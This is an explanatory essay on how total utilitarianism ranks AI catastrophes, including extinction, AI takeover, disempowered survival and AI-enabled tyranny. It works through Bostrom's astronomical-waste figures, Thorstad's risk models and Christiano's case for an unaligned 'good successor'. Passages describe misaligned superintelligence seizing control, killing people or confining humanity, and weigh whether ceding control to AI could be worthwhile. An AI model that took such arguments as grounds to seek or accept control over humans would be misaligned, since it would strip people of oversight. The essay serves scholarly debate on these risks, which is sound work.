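# How total utilitarianism ranks AI catastrophes: extinction, AI takeover, disempowered survival and human tyranny

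## What total utilitarianism counts, and the outcomes it is asked to rank

Total utilitarianism, which philosophers often call totalism, is the view that the better of two outcomes is always the one with the larger sum of welfare, whoever has that welfare and whenever they live. Welfare means how well or badly a life goes for the one living it. The view grew out of the utilitarian tradition of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick concluded that a population should ideally grow until total happiness, not average happiness, reaches its peak.

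Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied totalism to the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. Humanity might die out, AI systems might take over the world, humans might live on without controlling anything important, or a dictator might use AI to rule forever. A totalist cannot simply assume that extinction is the worst of these, because most of the welfare at stake may depend on what somebody eventually does with cosmic resources, the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could reach and use.

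### Whose welfare goes into the sum

If *w₁* is the lifetime welfare of one individual, *w₂* that of another, and so on through everyone who ever lives, the value of an outcome is:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

An "outcome" here is the whole history of the universe, past and future. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in the textbook chapter *Population Ethics*, write total welfare as N × Q, the number of individuals times their average welfare. They compare a world of 100 people at welfare level 10 with a world of 200 people at level 5. Both total 1,000, so a totalist ranks them equal, while someone who cared only about average welfare would prefer the smaller world.

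Greaves points out in the survey *Population axiology* that the arithmetic needs a meaningful zero. Philosophers usually put it where a life stops being worth living. A life below zero is worse for the one living it than no life at all, and it lowers the total. Moving the zero up by four units in the example would change the totals to 600 and 200, breaking the tie.

The formula doesn't depend on what kind of being each individual is. As Mulgan explains in *Utilitarianism*, utilitarians are impartial between species, and more generally between all kinds of beings for whom things can go well. A human's pleasure in a symphony may count for far more than any pleasure a spider has, but only because there is more of it. If the spider could appreciate Mozart, its pleasure would count as much as ours. Any being whose welfare counts morally is a moral patient.

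Total utilitarianism also gives a benefit the same weight whenever it occurs. Economists often give future benefits less weight. Mulgan calculates that, at a discount of 5% a year, spending one dollar today to avert a catastrophe five hundred years away is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost at least about $137 billion. A totalist can discount future benefits for uncertainty, since the people who would receive them may never exist, but not just because the benefits come later.

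The last kind of impartiality concerns what a mind is made of. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, held that whether a mind runs on silicon or biological tissue makes no moral difference, provided the material does not affect how the mind functions or whether it is conscious. A totalist need not believe that any computer has welfare, only that if one did, its welfare would count in full.

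### Experience or preference

Totalism is a rule for adding up welfare, but it doesn't define welfare. Hedonistic totalists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. On their view, a being without consciousness has no welfare, so a galaxy full of intelligent but unconscious machines adds nothing to the total.

Preference totalists hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. One can get what one wants without feeling anything or even finding out, so it is less obvious that welfare on this view requires consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that it does not. They note that most theories of desire tie it to motivation and behavior rather than felt experience. They also see no good reason why a being should need experience to have welfare if a conscious being's welfare can rise or fall without any change in its experience.

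Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, grants for the sake of argument that an unconscious system could have preferences, but denies that it could be a welfare subject, a being for which things can go well or badly. Some philosophers think that wanting something just is being disposed to take pleasure in it. If they are right, a system that cannot feel has no preferences, so the preference view also implies that it is not a welfare subject.

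Experts lean toward the view that welfare requires consciousness. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields how likely it is that a computer system could have welfare without the capacity for subjective experience. The median of the 50 answers was 10%, and the mean was about 20%. But many respondents gave no reasons, and some wrote that they had hardly thought about the question, so the answers probably reflect first reactions more than settled views.

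The disagreement has large consequences for AI catastrophes. Suppose an AI civilization fills the galaxy and is not conscious. A hedonistic totalist values it exactly as much as empty space, while a preference totalist might value it very highly. (Whether AI systems could in fact be conscious, or have desires of the right kind, is a further dispute.)

### Why a totalist counts missing people as a loss

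On totalism, we can improve the world either by making existing lives better or by adding good lives. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill note that creating a new person at welfare level 100 is therefore better than lifting an existing person from level 1 to level 100, since the first adds 100 units of welfare and the second adds 99. Likewise, if extinction prevents a trillion happy lives, the world is worse by all the welfare those lives would have contained, even though nobody is around to miss it. Many people reject this. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that we favor making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill reply by imagining a world in which nearly everyone has an excellent life and a few people suffer from a rare disease that makes life not worth living. If happy lives count for nothing and miserable ones still count against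 a world, an empty universe would be better than that one, which few people believe. More complicated versions of the neutral view avoid this conclusion by treating the two worlds as incomparable, but then they cannot rank the populated world as better.

An older complaint is that totalism treats people as containers of utility, each replaceable by another that holds as much. The chapter *Person-affecting utilitarianism* partly defends totalism by arguing that the complaint applies only to versions that value welfare impersonally, not to total utilitarianism as such. The complaint is more serious than usual in the case of AI, since the replacement need not be human.

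The best-known problem for totalism is what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. His 1984 formulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population that would be better even though its members have lives "barely worth living". For example, ten billion people at level 100 have a total of one trillion units of welfare, and more than a hundred trillion people at level 0.01 have a larger total. Nebel's *Totalism without Repugnance* gives a version in which the larger population consists of oysters or newborn infants whose short lives contain only mild pleasures. That version is close to the AI case, where somebody might be able to choose between a few minds with rich experiences and a huge number of very simple ones.

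Some totalists accept the conclusion. They argue that human intuition is bad at very large numbers, and that a life barely worth living is, by definition, worth living. They also argue that the alternatives have problems. Judging worlds by average welfare, for instance, implies that it can be better to add a few tortured people than many people whose lives are good but below average. Greaves's survey describes theorems proving that no theory of population can satisfy every condition that seems compelling at first, so choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

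### The four catastrophes

| Outcome | People alive now | Cosmic resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Empty extinction**: humans die out and no AI civilization from Earth takes their place | They die | Nobody from Earth uses them |
| **AI takeover**: AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control of the future | They may die or survive | The AI systems use them for their own goals |
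| **Disempowered survival**: humans live on but have no say over cosmic resources | They live, perhaps comfortably | Someone other than humanity decides, most likely AI systems |
| **Human tyranny**: one person or a small group gains lasting control of the world with the help of AI | Most of them probably live, under rulers they cannot remove | The rulers decide |

The categories overlap. A takeover in which the AI systems leave people alone is also a case of disempowered survival. A separate name for disempowered survival is still useful, because people often confuse whether humans survive with who decides how cosmic resources are used. Whether a takeover kills everyone or leaves everyone in comfort matters enormously to people alive today, but it may make almost no difference to how the galaxy is used, since the same AI systems are in charge either way. Under human tyranny, by contrast,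 humans both survive and stay in control, though only a handful of them have that control.

A totalist cares about both the people alive today and those who could live later, but the larger group matters more in total. On a view that sums welfare, the importance of an effect grows in proportion to the number of individuals it touches, as Tarsney and Thomas observe in *Non Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. Suppose the future could hold a million times as many lives as the eight billion on Earth today, each about as good as ours. (Published estimates of what space could support go far higher.) Then the welfare of everyone now alive is about a millionth of what is at stake. Their deaths would still count in full and would be a worse disaster than any in history, but they would not settle the ranking unless those people's survival also changed what happened to the rest.

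Writers often call all four outcomes existential catastrophes, meaning events that destroy, or permanently and drastically reduce, the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. This label can hide a judgment about value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define existential catastrophe in terms of lost expected value, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tentatively suggests that lost potential, properly understood, means the same thing. If so, classifying an AI takeover as an existential catastrophe requires a view on how much value an AI civilization would produce.

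### The order and the gaps

We can compare such outcomes on a single scale, where 1 is the best achievable future and 0 is a universe without welfare. Below 0, suffering outweighs happiness. Empty extinction is close to 0 if we ignore the animals that would remain on Earth and any civilizations elsewhere. A future at −1 would contain as much net suffering as the best future contains net happiness, and the theory allows values below −1.

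Choosing between risky options requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Suppose two totalists agree that outcome A is better than B and B is better than C. The first values A, B and C at 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and the second values them at 0.9, 0.01 and 0. They can have B for certain or flip a coin between A and C. An option's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so the coin flip is worth (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.45 to both. The first totalist should therefore take B, and the second should flip the coin. If B is disempowered survival and C is empty extinction, they disagree about whether to risk human extinction for a chance at A.

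Totalism alone does not require anyone to flip the coin. Mulgan lists the rule of maximizing expected value as a separate claim, and a risk-averse totalist could decline the bet. But most of the arguments about AI catastrophes assume the rule.

### Four factors

Where an outcome lands on the scale depends on what its civilization does with what it has. One can take the N in N × Q apart to show this:

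value = total resources × share used × share of that devoted to minds with welfare × minds per unit of resources × average welfare

This formula is a bookkeeping aid and doesn't come from the literature. Total resources are roughly the same for every outcome, so that leaves four factors to argue about. Dividing an outcome's result by the result for the best achievable future puts it on the scale above. Empty extinction scores zero because the share of resources used is zero. An unconscious AI civilization might use all the resources, but a hedonist would still give it zero on the next factor.

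Because the factors multiply, a future can score high on one and still rank low overall. One civilization might spread over 90% of the reachable resources but devote only 1% of what it uses to minds with welfare, while another reaches only 10% but devotes all of it to such minds. If the minds are equally happy and equally numerous per unit of resources devoted to them, the smaller civilization contains about eleven times as much welfare (0.1 against 0.009).

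The factors are not independent. Giving each mind more resources might make it happier, but it leaves room for fewer minds. The repugnant conclusion comes from taking this trade-off to the extreme, favoring the number of minds over the welfare of each. Human survival affects the total only through the welfare of the humans and any influence they have on how the remaining resources are used.

Only average welfare can be negative, and when it is, increasing the other factors makes the total worse. A miserable civilization confined to one planet falls slightly below empty extinction, but if it spreads across the galaxy with the same average welfare, it falls far below.

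## 1984 to 2013: why losing control of the future was classed with extinction

The argument for ranking a loss of control close to extinction began in the debate over nuclear war. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three successively worse outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war, since that difference accounts for nearly all of the deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

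The reason is that the surviving 1% could continue the history of civilization, which a war without survivors would end. Civilization began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If this possible history were a day, Parfit wrote, everything so far would take up only a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds, for five thousand years out of a billion).

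Parfit expected two very different groups to agree about how bad extinction would be. Classical utilitarians would point to the lost happiness, as Sidgwick did in calling the destruction of mankind by far the greatest conceivable crime. Others, who see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care about science, art and progress toward a just world, would say that the highest achievements of these kinds still lie ahead. Only the first reason is totalist, and the two can support different conclusions if some people survive but lose control of the future.

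The Cold War slogan "better red than dead" also compared domination with death. McMahan (1986) objected that this comparison was too narrow, perhaps most importantly because it ignored nuclear war's effects on future generations. Domination, if it were permanent, would affect everyone who came later too.

### From one planet to ten trillion stars

Parfit counted only the time left on Earth. Bostrom (2003), in the paper *Astronomical Waste*, added the rest of our cosmic neighborhood. The more cautious of the paper's two main estimates assumes that people stay biological:

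1. The Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars.
2. Suppose that an average star can sustain about 10¹⁰ (ten billion) people.
3. Then 10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³ people could live there at once.
4. A century is about 3 × 10⁹ seconds. If people live for about a century, a population of 10²³ gets through about 3 × 10¹³ lives per second, so each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses over ten trillion potential lives.

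The other estimate allows for digital people. Bostrom assumed that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer, which he took as a typical estimate. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but Bostrom's argument holds as long as both numbers are huge and the lives are worth living. He thought the second condition was a modest assumption, because a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably also give its members decent lives.

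Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed for a totalist, even though these numbers seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a small fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that a civilization could flourish across the supercluster for a billion years, with about the same welfare each year, and that a late start doesn't postpone the end. A delay of D years then loses D/1,000,000,000 of the total welfare. Cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point gains 1/100 of the total in expectation. The two are equal when D is 10 million years. If the civilization could last several billion years, the break-even delay is longer, and Bostrom put it at over 10 million years.

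If only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter, Bostrom estimated, the harm of sudden extinction would mainly be the loss of about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a terrible disaster, but of roughly the same order as poverty or disease. The comparison would change if some people alive today could live long enough to benefit from space colonization themselves. On this view, an AI takeover that leaves everybody in comfort avoids most of what makes extinction bad, whereas on the totalist view it avoids almost none of it.

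### One class for two kinds of loss

For a total utilitarian, if happy people never settle other star systems, the loss is the same whether humans are extinct or merely unable to get there. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) had already defined existential risk to include any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, as well as extinction. Bostrom's example is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade, which would be horrible but not an existential disaster, because humanity could eventually recover. A similar regime that never ended could be one.

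Bostrom sorted such disasters into four groups, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". "Posthumanity" in the table means a society of beings greatly enhanced by technology.

| Group | What happens | Where misaligned superintelligence fits | Where global tyranny fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, by accident or on purpose | It annihilates humankind in pursuit of a mistaken goal | Not listed |
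| Crunches | Human life continues but never develops into posthumanity | Not listed | A stable world government stops technological progress for good |
| Shrieks | Some form of posthumanity arises but realizes only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable | It takes over and pursues faulty goals | A repressive world regime decides to realize very little, perhaps after a small group picks the first superintelligence's goals |
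| Whimpers | A posthuman civilization arises, then slowly loses nearly everything we value | Not listed | Not listed |

Misaligned superintelligence appears twice. Bostrom's example of a bang is a system that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. But the calculator is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, so if it lasts and spreads, intelligent life from Earth has not died out, and the disaster looks more like a shriek. The case closest to disempowered survival is in a footnote, where Bostrom considered a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. He thought this would count as a shriek unless the system was too limited to be a form of posthumanity itself.

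Tyranny also appears twice, once with rulers who freeze technology and once with rulers who use it for their own ends. Bostrom also described a takeover by an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer, that makes itself far more intelligent than everyone else and shapes the world to its own preferences. He wrote that in the worst case such a world would be "worse than worthless".

In 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom replaced these groups with four plainer classes. They turn on technological maturity, meaning that a civilization has come close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve:

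- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is irreparably and badly flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

"Humanity" here meant Earth-originating intelligent life, so a machine civilization could count as humanity reaching maturity even with no humans left alive. An AI takeover therefore fits best under flawed realization, and one of Bostrom's examples was a world in which machines without consciousness replace people. Human tyranny can be stagnation or flawed realization, again depending on what the rulers do with technology.

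Neither list ranks its members. All of them count as existential catastrophes because each loses most of the future's potential. The term covers a future that loses 99% of that potential, one that loses all of it, and one with negative total value. Ranking them requires a numerical estimate of the value of each outcome.

### Ten billion people around one star

Suppose that AI systems take over, leave people the Sun, and use all the other stars for purposes that produce no welfare. Ten billion people live well around one star for as long as it suits them. Had humans kept control, 10²³ people could have lived equally well across the supercluster. Bostrom's figures give

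10¹⁰ / 10²³ = 10⁻¹³,

or one part in ten trillion. On the scale where empty extinction is 0 and the best achievable future is 1, disempowered survival comes out at 0.0000000000001. (This takes human control to mean the best future, though a future can also fall well short without any catastrophe.)

Digital minds can make the fraction even smaller. If the best future contains 10³⁸ digital minds while the ten billion people remain biological, the fraction is one part in 10²⁸. If those people can use their own star to run digital minds, the fraction goes back to one part in 10¹³, because they have one of the 10¹³ stars.

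Disempowered survival still ranks above empty extinction, and in everyday terms it is much better. Ten billion people living for a century each, over a billion years, make 10¹⁷ good lives, nearly a million times as many lives as in all of history so far. This is about the size of the gap that Parfit wanted people to notice between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone, provided the survivors stay on Earth. Once the comparison includes the supercluster, that whole gap is no more than 10⁻¹³ of the value at stake.

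That changes what a totalist should think of Parfit's own war. Imagine that it kills 99% of people and sets civilization back 10,000 years, after which the survivors rebuild and go on to settle the stars. The setback costs 10,000 years out of a billion, or one part in 100,000. A bloodless AI takeover that confines everyone to the solar system forever costs everything except one part in ten trillion. By this reckoning the takeover is about 100,000 times worse than the war, even though nobody dies in it. (Recovery is not certain. Bostrom worried in 2002 that a collapsed civilization might find the easily reached coal, oil and minerals already gone.)

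The small gap also affects risky choices. Suppose a totalist who maximizes expected value must choose between certain disempowered survival and a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of full human control and otherwise extinction. The gamble is worth 10⁻¹² of the value of full human control, ten times as much as the certain option, so the totalist takes it. This follows from the numbers, but many people will see it as a reason to doubt totalism, expected value, or both.

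All this depends on humans getting essentially nothing beyond their own star. If the AI systems gave them 1% of the supercluster, they would have 10¹¹ stars and room for 10²¹ people, and the outcome would score 0.01. Even a millionth of the stars would be worth ten million times as much as one star. Humans who owned a millionth of the supercluster would have some say over cosmic resources, so strictly speaking this would no longer be disempowered survival. But humans can receive stars only if they survive, which is one reason survival could matter a great deal to a totalist.

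A second way is that humans might one day regain control. Extinction is permanent if nobody can bring humans back, while rule by AI systems may not be. Suppose people under such rule had a one-in-a-million chance of winning back the whole supercluster while nearly all of it was still unused. Their situation would be worth about 10⁻⁶, again ten million times the value of the one star they hold. So the near-tie with extinction requires lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that govern the future.

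The near-tie also assumes that value keeps adding up as the number of people grows. Parfit's second group, who care about the highest achievements in art and science, might think that ten billion free and comfortable people around a single star could reach most of them. In 2003 Bostrom replied to views of this sort that the case for settling the stars survives if even one significant part of what is good adds up across people. Someone who thinks that no part does can reject the one-in-ten-trillion figure. A totalist can't, but may still object that an AI civilization could have value of its own. If so, every takeover would be worth well above zero, but the gap in value between killing humans and sparing them would stay about as small as before.

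### Whether the future would be that long

The figures above assume a billion years without an existential catastrophe. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) questions that assumption while accepting totalism and expected value. People who worry about existential risk often think it is very high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Thorstad uses a round figure of 20% a century to represent such views and calculates the future's value if the risk never falls.

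Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity has a probability of 1 − *r* of getting through the first century, (1 − *r*)² of getting through the first two, and so on. Adding these up gives an expected value of

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

At 20% risk this is 4*v*, so the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century. At 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand times as much. Reducing the risk in this century by a fraction *f* gains *fv*, which is never more than the value of one century, because the people it saves face the same risk in the next. Letting later centuries be better than earlier ones raises the total less than one might expect. The value of a civilization that spreads in every direction at constant speed might grow with the cube of time, but at 20% risk the sum is still only about 2,400 times *v*.

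Thorstad leaves out catastrophes that people survive, but the model is easy to extend to them. The table covers a billion years, and its unit of value is one century of ten billion people living well. It ignores travel time and uses the same risk of human extinction whether or not people are in control. Empty extinction scores zero in every row.

| Risk of extinction | Humans control the supercluster | Humans keep one star |
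|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁰ | 10⁷ |
| 20% a century forever | About 4 (they die out before they spread) | About 4 |
| 20% a century for two centuries, then none | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10⁶ |
| 1% chance of no risk, otherwise 20% a century forever | 10¹⁸ | 10⁵ |

In the second row, humans would never have used the other stars, so disempowered survival is as good as human control and only extinction is worse. Extinction is also a smaller loss in absolute terms, four good centuries instead of ten million. Losing control could even be a large improvement if the AI systems protected humans from every danger, because disempowered people could then expect ten million centuries, compared with four under their own government.

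The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. Technology has given people the means to destroy themselves before they have learned to manage it, but if they survive this period, the risk may fall and stay low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Under this hypothesis, the gap between control and disempowered survival is again a factor of ten trillion, as the third row of the table shows.

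Thorstad agrees that the hypothesis would be enough, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk extremely low. If there are two dangerous centuries with a 20% risk each, and the risk afterward is 0.01% per century, an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life. If there are fifty dangerous centuries, the same action is worth a tenth of one century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before they end. Even 0.01% is far too high for the future Bostrom describes. A civilization that expects to last a billion years needs a risk of about one in ten million per century, two million times lower than 20%.

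Would the risk really fall that far? Thorstad goes through three reasons for thinking so and finds none of them sufficient:

- People might become wiser, for instance by uniting. But a united world would have only about twenty times as much reason to guard against extinction as a country with 5% of the world's population, and China and India each have more than 15%.
- Richer societies might spend more on safety. The economic model behind this idea, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, treats consumption as the source of risk, while pessimists mostly worry about new technology.
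- People might spread to other planets, which would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes. Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in ten thousand per century, though, and a few colonists on Mars would not stop a superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

Other writers think Thorstad asks for too much certainty. Chappell, a co-author of the *Population Ethics* chapter, argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that even a 99% chance that the future is small barely lowers its expected value, as the last row of the table shows. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes a similar reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, assuming a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity before it gets there. Together these assumptions divide the value of preventing an extinction by about a hundred, which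 hardly matters when estimates of the future population reach 10⁵².

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answers that one can't simply assume a 1% chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true. The hypothesis combines several strong claims: risk is startlingly high now, it will drop by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for a million or a billion years. Thorstad argues that anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as a dictator named Carol who tortures all living beings for a very long time, and that most of them deserve negligible probabilities. Chappell replies in the comments that the time of perils is far more credible than the Carol scenario, and that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works.

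So the dispute is partly about how small a probability has to be before it stops mattering. In the table, a risk-free future is worth 10²⁰ centuries and a permanently dangerous one about four. The risk-free future therefore accounts for most of the expected value of human control unless its probability is below about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Thorstad doubts it is obvious that the right probability is near 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵. But at 10⁻¹⁵, human control would still be worth about 100,000 centuries, and disempowered survival about four. Some writers have proposed ignoring probabilities below a cutoff. The cutoffs Thorstad lists range from about 10⁻⁵, which Condorcet suggested, down to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Someone who adopts Condorcet's cutoff and thinks the risk-free future is less likely than that should treat human control and disempowered survival as about equally good, with extinction well below both.

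The future also stays enormous if the risk falls gradually. As a reader noted under Chappell's post, it is enough for the risk in the Nth century to shrink in proportion to 1/N. If the risk is 20% in the first century, 10% in the second, about 7% in the third, and so on, humanity can expect to last around 430,000 of the next ten million centuries, compared with four if the risk stayed at 20%. This assumes much less than a fall to nearly zero within a few generations, but the risk must still keep shrinking for a very long time.

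A valuable future also doesn't have to be long. Bentham's Bulldog points out that a space civilization doomed to destroy itself after 10,000 years might still create vast numbers of happy digital minds. With Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ minds per star, a single star could host 10²⁷ century-long lives in that time, ten billion times as many as a population of ten billion biological people would have in a billion years. So if digital minds can be happy, losing control could mean losing nearly all of the future's value even in a fairly dangerous universe, provided that humans would have had time to build them.

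Thorstad's paper sets aside another reason why risk might fall, which is that AI itself could end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay in reply to Thorstad, argues that superintelligence is either impossible or a transition people go through once, so if they survive it, they do not face that risk again every century. A benign superintelligence in sole control might also remove the other threats to human survival, as long as it did so permanently.

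However, a system able to guard a civilization for a billion years could also keep humans out of power for just as long. If AI makes a long future possible, whoever controls the AI when the danger ends probably also controls the ten trillion stars. Humans who survive the danger without controlling the AI would get the ten million centuries in the right-hand column of the table's first row, but lose the 10²⁰ beside it.

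## 2014 to 2022: whether an AI civilization would contain welfare

If people keep one star and the AI systems that hold the rest have no welfare, a takeover is better than empty extinction by one part in ten trillion. The margin can be larger only if there is someone to benefit from the other stars.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society that he compared to a Disneyland without children. It would be far richer and more inventive than ours and contain structures more intelligent than anything on Earth today, but nothing in it would be conscious and it would have no members whose welfare matters.

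Bostrom worried that competition alone could cause this, without any machine rebelling. In his scenario, the economy runs on digital copies of human minds. Employers prefer copies that skip leisure, and then they find that specialized modules can do parts of each copy's job more cheaply. Eventually modules trade with other modules, and no whole minds are left to benefit.

For a hedonistic totalist, this society scores 0 however rich and inventive it becomes.

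### Caring about an AI and wanting it in charge

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published an essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He used "unaligned" to mean an AI that does not try to do what its operators want, and asked whether we could ever be happy for such an AI to inherit the universe.

This is a different question from whether the AI deserves moral concern, though the two are easy to confuse. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later commentary, explains that an AI can be a moral patient, capable of suffering, without having preferences that would make it a desirable ruler. Christiano feared that compassionate people who argue for AI welfare would end up arguing that we should welcome whatever AI systems choose to do.

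The distinction matters a great deal under totalism. If a superintelligence feels constant bliss but turns every star into unconscious calculating machines, the galaxy contains one happy mind, and the outcome scores about 0 unless that mind's welfare is astronomically large. If a superintelligence feels nothing itself but fills the galaxy with happy minds, the outcome could score close to 1. Christiano wrote in the comments that an AI's preferences matter far more than its experience, and doubted that an AI indifferent to welfare would create much welfare by accident.

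Many people think of AI systems as our children, and parents can be happy for children who want strange things. Christiano thought it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations. We can imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing profit, or some distorted version of it. This might be valuable in itself, but that isn't obvious. Our sympathies may not help us judge whether such an AI is valuable, because developers can optimize a system to seem sympathetic. It might be better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted its value would look like a moral monster.

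An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, makes a similar contrast. Its author worries about amoral, profit-maximizing AIs taking control of most of the world's resources, and would much rather hand control to AIs that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions. The author also worries about AIs that lock in the moral beliefs of people alive today, so on this view, faithfully copying our current values is not enough either.

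Christiano called an AI a "good successor" if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI would produce the best achievable future, worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9. Giving control to a good successor must therefore be worth more than 0.9, and many AI civilizations could contain enormous amounts of welfare and still fall below that threshold.

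Christiano guessed that unaligned AI with good values of its own could recover about 25% of the expected value we lose by failing at alignment. He said more thinking might move that number to 0% or above 90%. On the same simplifying assumption, an average takeover would be worth 0.25, which is far below the threshold for a good successor but trillions of times better than a future with ten billion people around one star. Christiano finds literal total utilitarianism unappealing, so his guess isn't strictly totalist.

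### The simulated civilization

To show that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, Christiano described an admittedly implausible way of building one:

1. Simulate a planet like Earth and let life evolve, restarting as often as necessary, until an intelligent civilization appears.
2. Stop when the civilization is slightly less mature than ours.
3. Test whether its members are "nice", meaning that in our position they would give control to a civilization like themselves rather than risk extinction.
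4. If they pass, show them the real world and let them have it.

If every civilization in the universe did this, they would in effect swap homes, and none would have to take the 10% risk of extinction. Without the test, nice civilizations would give up their planets while selfish ones kept theirs and gained others. Testing requires more attempts. If only a tenth of civilizations are willing to take part, for example, the simulators need about ten attempts to find one.

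Christiano also gave a selfish reason to be nice. People considering the plan might themselves be the ones being tested in a simulation, and if so, they would get out by agreeing to hand over control.

A totalist can make the argument without the swap or the selfish reason. If the simulated beings come from the same range of possible civilizations as we do, and we know nothing else about either, we should expect them to create about as much welfare as we would. The argument gets weaker as the AI's origins become less like ours. Christiano didn't think small differences would matter much, such as simulated planets being 10% smaller than real ones, but nobody trains today's AI systems by rerunning evolution.

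One commenter doubted that we understand alien societies well enough to predict what they would do with real power, and making that prediction might be as hard as alignment. Another objected that a good successor is an aligned AI under a different name, since we would trust the simulated civilization only because we expect it to want roughly what we want, or at least something we would approve of.

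This second objection depends partly on what "aligned" means. Suppose an AI buys apples because it thinks its owner likes them, but the owner prefers oranges. Christiano would call the AI aligned because it is trying to please its owner. An AI that ignored its owner and happened to buy oranges would be unaligned, even though the owner would get the preferred fruit. A totalist judges outcomes rather than intentions, and an AI with no interest in human wishes could still create a great deal of welfare. But the commenter is right that we can't pick out good successors without some standard of value, and for a totalist that standard is total welfare.

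Christiano still preferred aligned AI to unaligned AI, even if the unaligned AI was probably good, because people with an aligned AI can keep thinking about what to do. If they decide that a different kind of mind should take over from humanity, they can create it then. He saw handing over to the unaligned AI as a possible plan B if alignment proved too hard.

### Minds that get more out of a star

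How much welfare an AI civilization could contain also depends on how efficiently its minds turn resources into well-being. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argued that digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that do this with superhuman efficiency. The philosopher Robert Nozick had described a similar creature, the utility monster, as an objection to utilitarianism. It gains so much from any sacrifice that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else to it.

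Shulman and Bostrom listed nine ways in which digital minds might have an advantage:

| Path | How it could work |
|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Software can copy itself as fast as hardware becomes available |
| Cost of living | Virtual goods are cheaper than houses and cars, and digital minds don't age or fall ill |
| Subjective speed | A digital mind could think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than a human |
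| Hedonic skew | Designers could remove boredom and much of the pain, so that good experiences take up more of a life |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures could be more intense than any that human brains can produce |
| Inexpensive preferences | A mind could want something trivially easy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist |
| Preference strength | A mind could have stronger desires than any human |
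| Objective goods | Knowledge, friendship, virtue and achievement could exceed human levels |
| Mind scale | Minds much smaller or larger than ours might produce more welfare for their cost |

The argument for more intense pleasures comes from evolution. An animal in a fire can lose all its future offspring within moments, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as many per second. Natural selection would therefore have favored making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance.

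The welfare gained by using fewer resources to support each mind is easier to quantify. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, so if the lives are equally good, digital minds produce 120 times as much welfare from the same energy.

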